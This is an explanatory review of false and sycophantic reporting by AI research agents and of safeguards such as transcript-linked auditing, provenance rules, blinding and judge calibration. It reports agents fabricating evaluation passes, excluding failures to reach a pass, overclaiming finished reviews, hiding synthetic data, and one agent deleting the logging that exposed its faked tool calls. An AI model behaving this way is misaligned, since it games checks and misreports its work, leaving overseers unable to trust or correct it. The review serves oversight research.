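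Accepting the conclusion while doubting the evidence matters for the next model, because limited capabilities are a good reason to think a model is safe only until a more capable one replaces it. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

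More access doesn't necessarily settle such disputes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

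An agent that wanted to please Anthropic could have chosen the most favourable of several defensible readings here, without inventing anything.

### One evaluation, two false passes

Suppose the company in the earlier example wants to know whether its next model will falsify results when it thinks nobody is checking. The company's agents are supposed to test the model on 500 simulated research projects and pass it if it falsifies results in no more than 2% of them. The lead has told the agents she hopes to deploy the model next month.

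In the fabricated version, the simulator fails to start, and the worker reports that the model passed with 8 falsifications. In the sycophantic version, the worker runs all 500 projects, and the model falsifies results in 31 of them, or 6.2%. The worker excludes 23 of these as too unrealistic, which leaves 8, or 1.6%, and reports a pass. The full write-up includes all these numbers, but the coordinating agent reports only that the model passed in its summary.

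| Who might discover the problem | Evaluation never run | Evaluation interpreted to please |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer with only the write-up | Has little to go on if the report is consistent | Can see the exclusions but may accept the excuse |
| AI reviewer with the logs | Can count the missing projects | Can read the 23 projects but may share the worker's judgement |
| The lead | Can ask for the logs or a second run | Can see the 31 falsifications in the write-up but wants a pass |
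| Outside expert | Needs the logs or a second run | Needs the 23 projects and time to assess them |

Anyone with reliable logs could quickly expose the fabricated evaluation, and if the worker could have altered the logs, someone could rerun the evaluation. Rerunning it wouldn't expose the sycophantic interpretation, because the model would probably falsify results about as often as before. Someone would have to read the 23 projects and judge whether they were too unrealistic, and experts might disagree.

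Even with these exclusions, the model's real rate of falsification could be higher than 6.2%. If the model can recognise unrealistic projects, it may have behaved well in some of the other 469 because it suspected a test.

The sycophantic write-up contains the number that should worry the lead, so a careful reader could object without seeing any logs. Readers can't infer the real rate from the fabricated write-up, and it could be 1% or 60%. The fabricated pass is therefore probably worse if nobody can check the logs or repeat the evaluation. If someone can, the sycophantic pass is more dangerous, because neither check would necessarily expose it.

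Chen and colleagues used a procedure that would make both versions harder. A separate evaluator scored each model. The agents had to describe their method before they saw any results, and the researchers then froze the description. A similar rule for safety evaluations would require the worker to say which kinds of project were too unrealistic before it knew which ones the model had failed.

But neither precaution would help with an honest mistake. Suppose the worker runs all 500 projects and accurately reports that the model falsified results in only 3, but the projects were in a folder with "honesty_test" in its name, and the model saw the name. The logs would match the report, and a second run would give much the same result. To discover the problem, someone would have to suspect the folder name and repeat the evaluation without it.

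## Which safeguards still work when few humans are checking?

If a company's agents write 10,000 reports and its staff can read 500, a safeguard that needs a person to read every report covers only 5%. At that scale, safeguards are useful if people do a fixed amount of work, such as writing a rule or labelling a sample, and software applies the results to every report. Several safeguards against false reports work this way, and some have good measured results. Safeguards against sycophancy can too, but their measured effects are mostly smaller, and it's harder to tell whether they have worked.

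### Comparing a claim with the transcript

A reviewer can check a report by looking at what the agent did, but a long session can have hundreds of steps. To find out whether five training runs took place, the reviewer has to find the relevant ones. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that organises the transcript around the claims in the final report.

LEDGER runs alongside the agent, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. It copies the transcript unchanged, and an ordinary program splits the copy into records of messages, tool calls and results. An AI model then groups these records into units, such as a command and its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting the data or running tests. Finally, the model adds labelled links to show, for example, that an action "produces" a file or a result "supports" a claim. In the example team, a reader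 could start from the claim that the filter helped in all five runs, follow the links back to a results table and the commands that produced it, and find only two training runs.

In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. The agent's final status mentioned one passing test run. The trace showed which behaviour each test covered, including an edge case the agent handled only after its first version had passed.

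By itself, LEDGER still needs a person for every item, because it only helps someone read. To cover thousands of reports, a company would need another model to do the reading. The researchers also didn't measure how many false claims LEDGER exposes, and some links may be wrong because a model draws them.

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) built an automated reader of this kind. One model reads the whole transcript in segments and flags possible violations of research integrity, citing the lines that show each one. A second model, from a different developer, checks these and looks for violations the first missed. An ordinary program makes sure that the first model covers every segment and that the cited lines exist.

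The researchers tested this on 60 transcripts labelled by 17 AI researchers and averaging about 800 steps each. The system found 83% of the labelled violations, and 87% of the violations it reported were real. Systematic reading was important. A cheaper second model found about 54% of the violations as part of the system, but only 23% when it searched alone.

With no human checks, a reviewer that caught 83% of the 500 false reports in the earlier illustration would miss about 84. About 228 got through when the reviewer caught half and people checked 10% of the work. Better automated reading could therefore catch more false reports than a modest amount of human review would. But these transcripts contained many violations, and a larger share of the alarms would be false in a company where violations were rare.

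RIDAR can also give an agent feedback while it works. In 60 matched pairs of projects, this feedback reduced the average number of violations left at the end by 37%, from 14.9 to 9.4. The true improvement may be smaller, because the same model helped give the feedback and count the remaining violations. Violations it tends to overlook would have been neither corrected nor counted. Siow and colleagues still recommend human review when the stakes are high.

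A transcript is evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers scored a self-modifying agent on how rarely its model faked tool calls. The agent removed the logging that exposed the fakes and got a perfect score, though the faking continued.

### How much the records add

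In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes to make sure neither system had memorised the answers.

In one experiment, researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. It had made up its own dataset or used only part of the one it was given, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. It hadn't looked at the test answers.

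Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to pursue. The researchers rearranged the scores of five candidates so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never did so when the scores agreed. A paper based on such a choice can mislead readers even if every number in it is real.

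Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, projects that might contain one of four flaws: poorly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused metrics or cherry-picked results. For each flaw, they used 200 projects, half of which contained it.

| What the auditor saw | Accuracy | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 51% | 47% | 44% |
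| The paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Access to the logs and code made it useful, but it still raised too many false alarms to work alone. If 50 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag about 39 of them, along with about 285 sound projects.

This model dates from 2025, so a newer one would probably do better. But the researchers planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match, which may have made those flaws easier to find than natural ones. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a conference that the systems' real misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, responded that such systems already come with disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. That's reasonable advice for a scientist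 with one project, but it doesn't help a lead who reads 5% of the write-ups.

The way a system organises its records also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves checkpoints and the origins of its results for auditing agents to use. Auditing agents were less accurate when they worked from the records of other research systems.

### Accepting only numbers with a recorded origin

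A company can also reject any number whose origin it can't establish. Zhou's pipeline, which analyses X-ray observations of black holes, does this automatically. A number can enter a report only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved analysis tool, was in the original request, or comes with a note of where it appears in a cited paper. Output from failed runs, synthetic data or ordinary command-line sessions doesn't count. The agents can't access the code that enforces the rule.

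In one run, an agent calculated two values in a command-line session because the approved tools couldn't. The rule would have excluded those values, and the final report listed both as not measured. The run still reproduced the other 12 of the 14 published results it was checking. Omitting the two values seems worthwhile, since a missing number does much less harm than one nobody can trace.

The rule is only as good as the approved tools, and agents write new ones when they need them. Each new tool must pass automatic tests and a code review by a model from a different developer. A person later decides whether to move it into a trusted collection, so the human work grows with the number of tools, not the number of reports. When Zhou planted 65 defects, 47 passed the automatic tests, and the reviewer stopped 46 of those. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes, although most of its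 objections pointed to real weaknesses.

A number with a genuine origin can still describe the wrong thing. To guard against this, the word-matching checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also scores ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different final digits. If k decoys score at least as well as the real number, the checker calculates:

p = (1 + k) / 11

The checker certifies the number only if it beats every decoy (p ≤ 0.1) and the words also match well enough. For example, one paper reported a score of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify the score.

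Human annotators agreed with 78 of the checker's 85 certifications (92%). But the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers, and most of the others were also sound. A company could therefore use it to approve about a quarter of the numbers without human review, but not to identify which of the rest are false.

Claims in words need a different check. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) had an agent compare 2,335 claims from fact-checking datasets with the evidence for them and send doubtful ones back to the author. It sent back 89% of the claims with missing, mixed or contradictory evidence, and 33% of the well-supported ones. That many false alarms would create a lot of unnecessary work for a human author, but if the author is an agent, they mostly use computing time.

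### Making it easier to admit failure

Letting agents report failure can prevent some false reports. Zhou cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which seven models received tasks with empty or insufficient data. When the instructions forbade them to report failure, the models used synthetic data without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs. When they could report failure, the rate fell to 3.2%. Even then, they created synthetic data in more than half of the runs, so the main change was that they disclosed it. The effect is unusually large for a change that needs no human review. The chance that someone else will check the result may also help, as in the telecoms tasks where the customer could see the state of the device.

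After OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. This scales well because the developer knows in advance that any claim of success is false.

Smyth and colleagues later tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after introducing this training. The models left 219 file reviews incomplete and gave misleading reports on 205 of them (93.6%). In 48.4% of the incomplete reviews, they explicitly claimed to have covered everything.

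That's a poor result, but it doesn't show that the training had no effect. The reviews in OverclaimBench could be finished, and a model that has learned to report a missing file may not have learned to admit that it stopped reading early. The study also didn't include a version of GPT-5.6 without the training, which might have made many more explicit false claims instead of just not mentioning the gap.

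The effect on the combined rate is less uncertain because that rate can't exceed 100%. If the models would have left the same reviews incomplete without the training, the training could have lowered the rate by at most 6.4 points. The training may have helped with impossible tasks, but it clearly didn't make these models honest about tasks they could have finished. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will solve the problem, because they think models are under pressure to appear to have finished their work throughout this stage of training.

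### Hiding what the judge doesn't need to know

Blinding removes information that could slant a judge's verdict, such as who wrote the work, what happens if it fails and what other people think of it. A judge can't favour the lead's preferred result if it doesn't know what she prefers. A program can remove this information from every write-up. Blinding also doesn't require anyone to know which beliefs are false, unlike the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed for reward training.

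Hiding authorship and stakes would probably help only a little, since both had small effects in the experiments described earlier. Other people's opinions may have more influence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, gave judges pairs of answers and sometimes added a statement that most people preferred the worse one. They measured:

bias sensitivity = correct verdicts that became wrong / all originally correct verdicts

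The statement overturned 8.8% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 43.6% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Some of these changes were probably just inconsistency. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5-Turbo's changes were much more one-sided, with 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

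Blinding can't remove flattery that is part of the work itself. When the researchers rewrote the worse answer to flatter or agree with the user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 8.1% of its correct verdicts and o4-mini reversed 14.8%. In the example team, the worker has read the lead's brief and may describe its results the way she would like. The company could hide her hopes from the worker too, or have the reviewer form a first opinion from the results table before it reads the write-up.

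Formatting can also influence a judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Converting every write-up to plain text would be an easy fix.

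A judge's memory of its earlier reviews can also affect its verdict. Zhou's code reviewer starts each submission with no memory of earlier ones, because a claim of prior approval can lead reviewing agents to approve insecure code. If the agent in charge disputes a rejection, though, the reviewer sees its old verdict along with the objection. This lets it correct real mistakes, but also exposes it again to the kind of pressure that makes models abandon correct answers.

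### Choosing and calibrating judges

Using a judge from another model family is a popular safeguard, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it reduced shared errors only slightly. It may help even less against sycophancy. Most developers train their models partly on human approval, so judges from different companies could all lean towards what the lead wants.

Differences between individual models can be much larger. Zhou tried eight models from five developers as the code reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that had passed the automatic tests, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. This suggests that a company should test its reviewers instead of assuming that any outside model will do. The results don't measure how much using a different family helps, because Zhou planted the defects, and a model reviewing code written by a model from its own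 family might miss different ones.

It should also test for bias separately from accuracy. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared two reward models that each judged about 83% of ordinary pairs correctly. Biasing cues overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

People can do this testing with a small sample. In Soumik's study, 400 comparisons with human labels were enough to show that one combination of methods raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points. The judge had to reason step by step, score the answers against a rubric, and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. The same combination made no clear difference for GPT-4o. Soumik did not measure sycophancy, but the approach would work for it too.

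A labelled sample can also correct the judge's overall approval rate. Experts who don't know the judge's verdicts or the lead's hopes assess a random set of write-ups. If the judge approves a share a of the sound ones, a share b of the unsound ones and a share A of all its work, then:

share of work that is sound = (A − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the judge approves 95% of the sound write-ups, 40% of the unsound ones and 73% overall. Then only 60% of the work is sound, and about 78% of the approved write-ups are sound. The limits of the audits described earlier also apply here. The company has to label a new sample when the judge or the type of work changes.

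### When there is a record to contradict

Safeguards against false reports scale better than safeguards against sycophancy, mainly because many false reports contradict a record that a program can check. The worker's claim of five training runs is an example. If the reviewer calls a 0.4-point gain encouraging, a program has no record it can use to check whether that description is too favorable.

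Some false reports are just as hard to catch. A log can show that an agent opened a proof, but not that it checked the argument carefully. Even a complete and authentic record may not be enough. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examined 12 claims from agent evaluations and found that neither transcripts nor generic signed receipts could settle any of them, because they left out information such as the test protocol or the full batch of results. Receipts designed for those specific claims settled all 12. A company that wants to check a claim automatically therefore has to decide in advance what evidence the claim will need.

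Some sycophantic judgements contradict a record. The same count that exposes the worker can also catch a reviewer that approves the claim of five runs to please the lead. Cherry-picked results may also show up in the logs, as they did for Luo and colleagues' auditor. If workers have to set their data-exclusion rules in advance, a program can flag exclusions added later.

A company can even create a record where none exists by giving the same write-up to two fresh copies of a reviewer, telling only one what the lead hopes for, and repeating this for hundreds of write-ups. If the copies that were told approve noticeably more often, the lead's hopes are influencing the verdicts. The comparison works on fuzzy tasks because it doesn't need human labels of which verdicts are right. But it can't detect a reviewer that is equally lenient either way, for example because it has learned that almost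 everyone hopes for a positive result.
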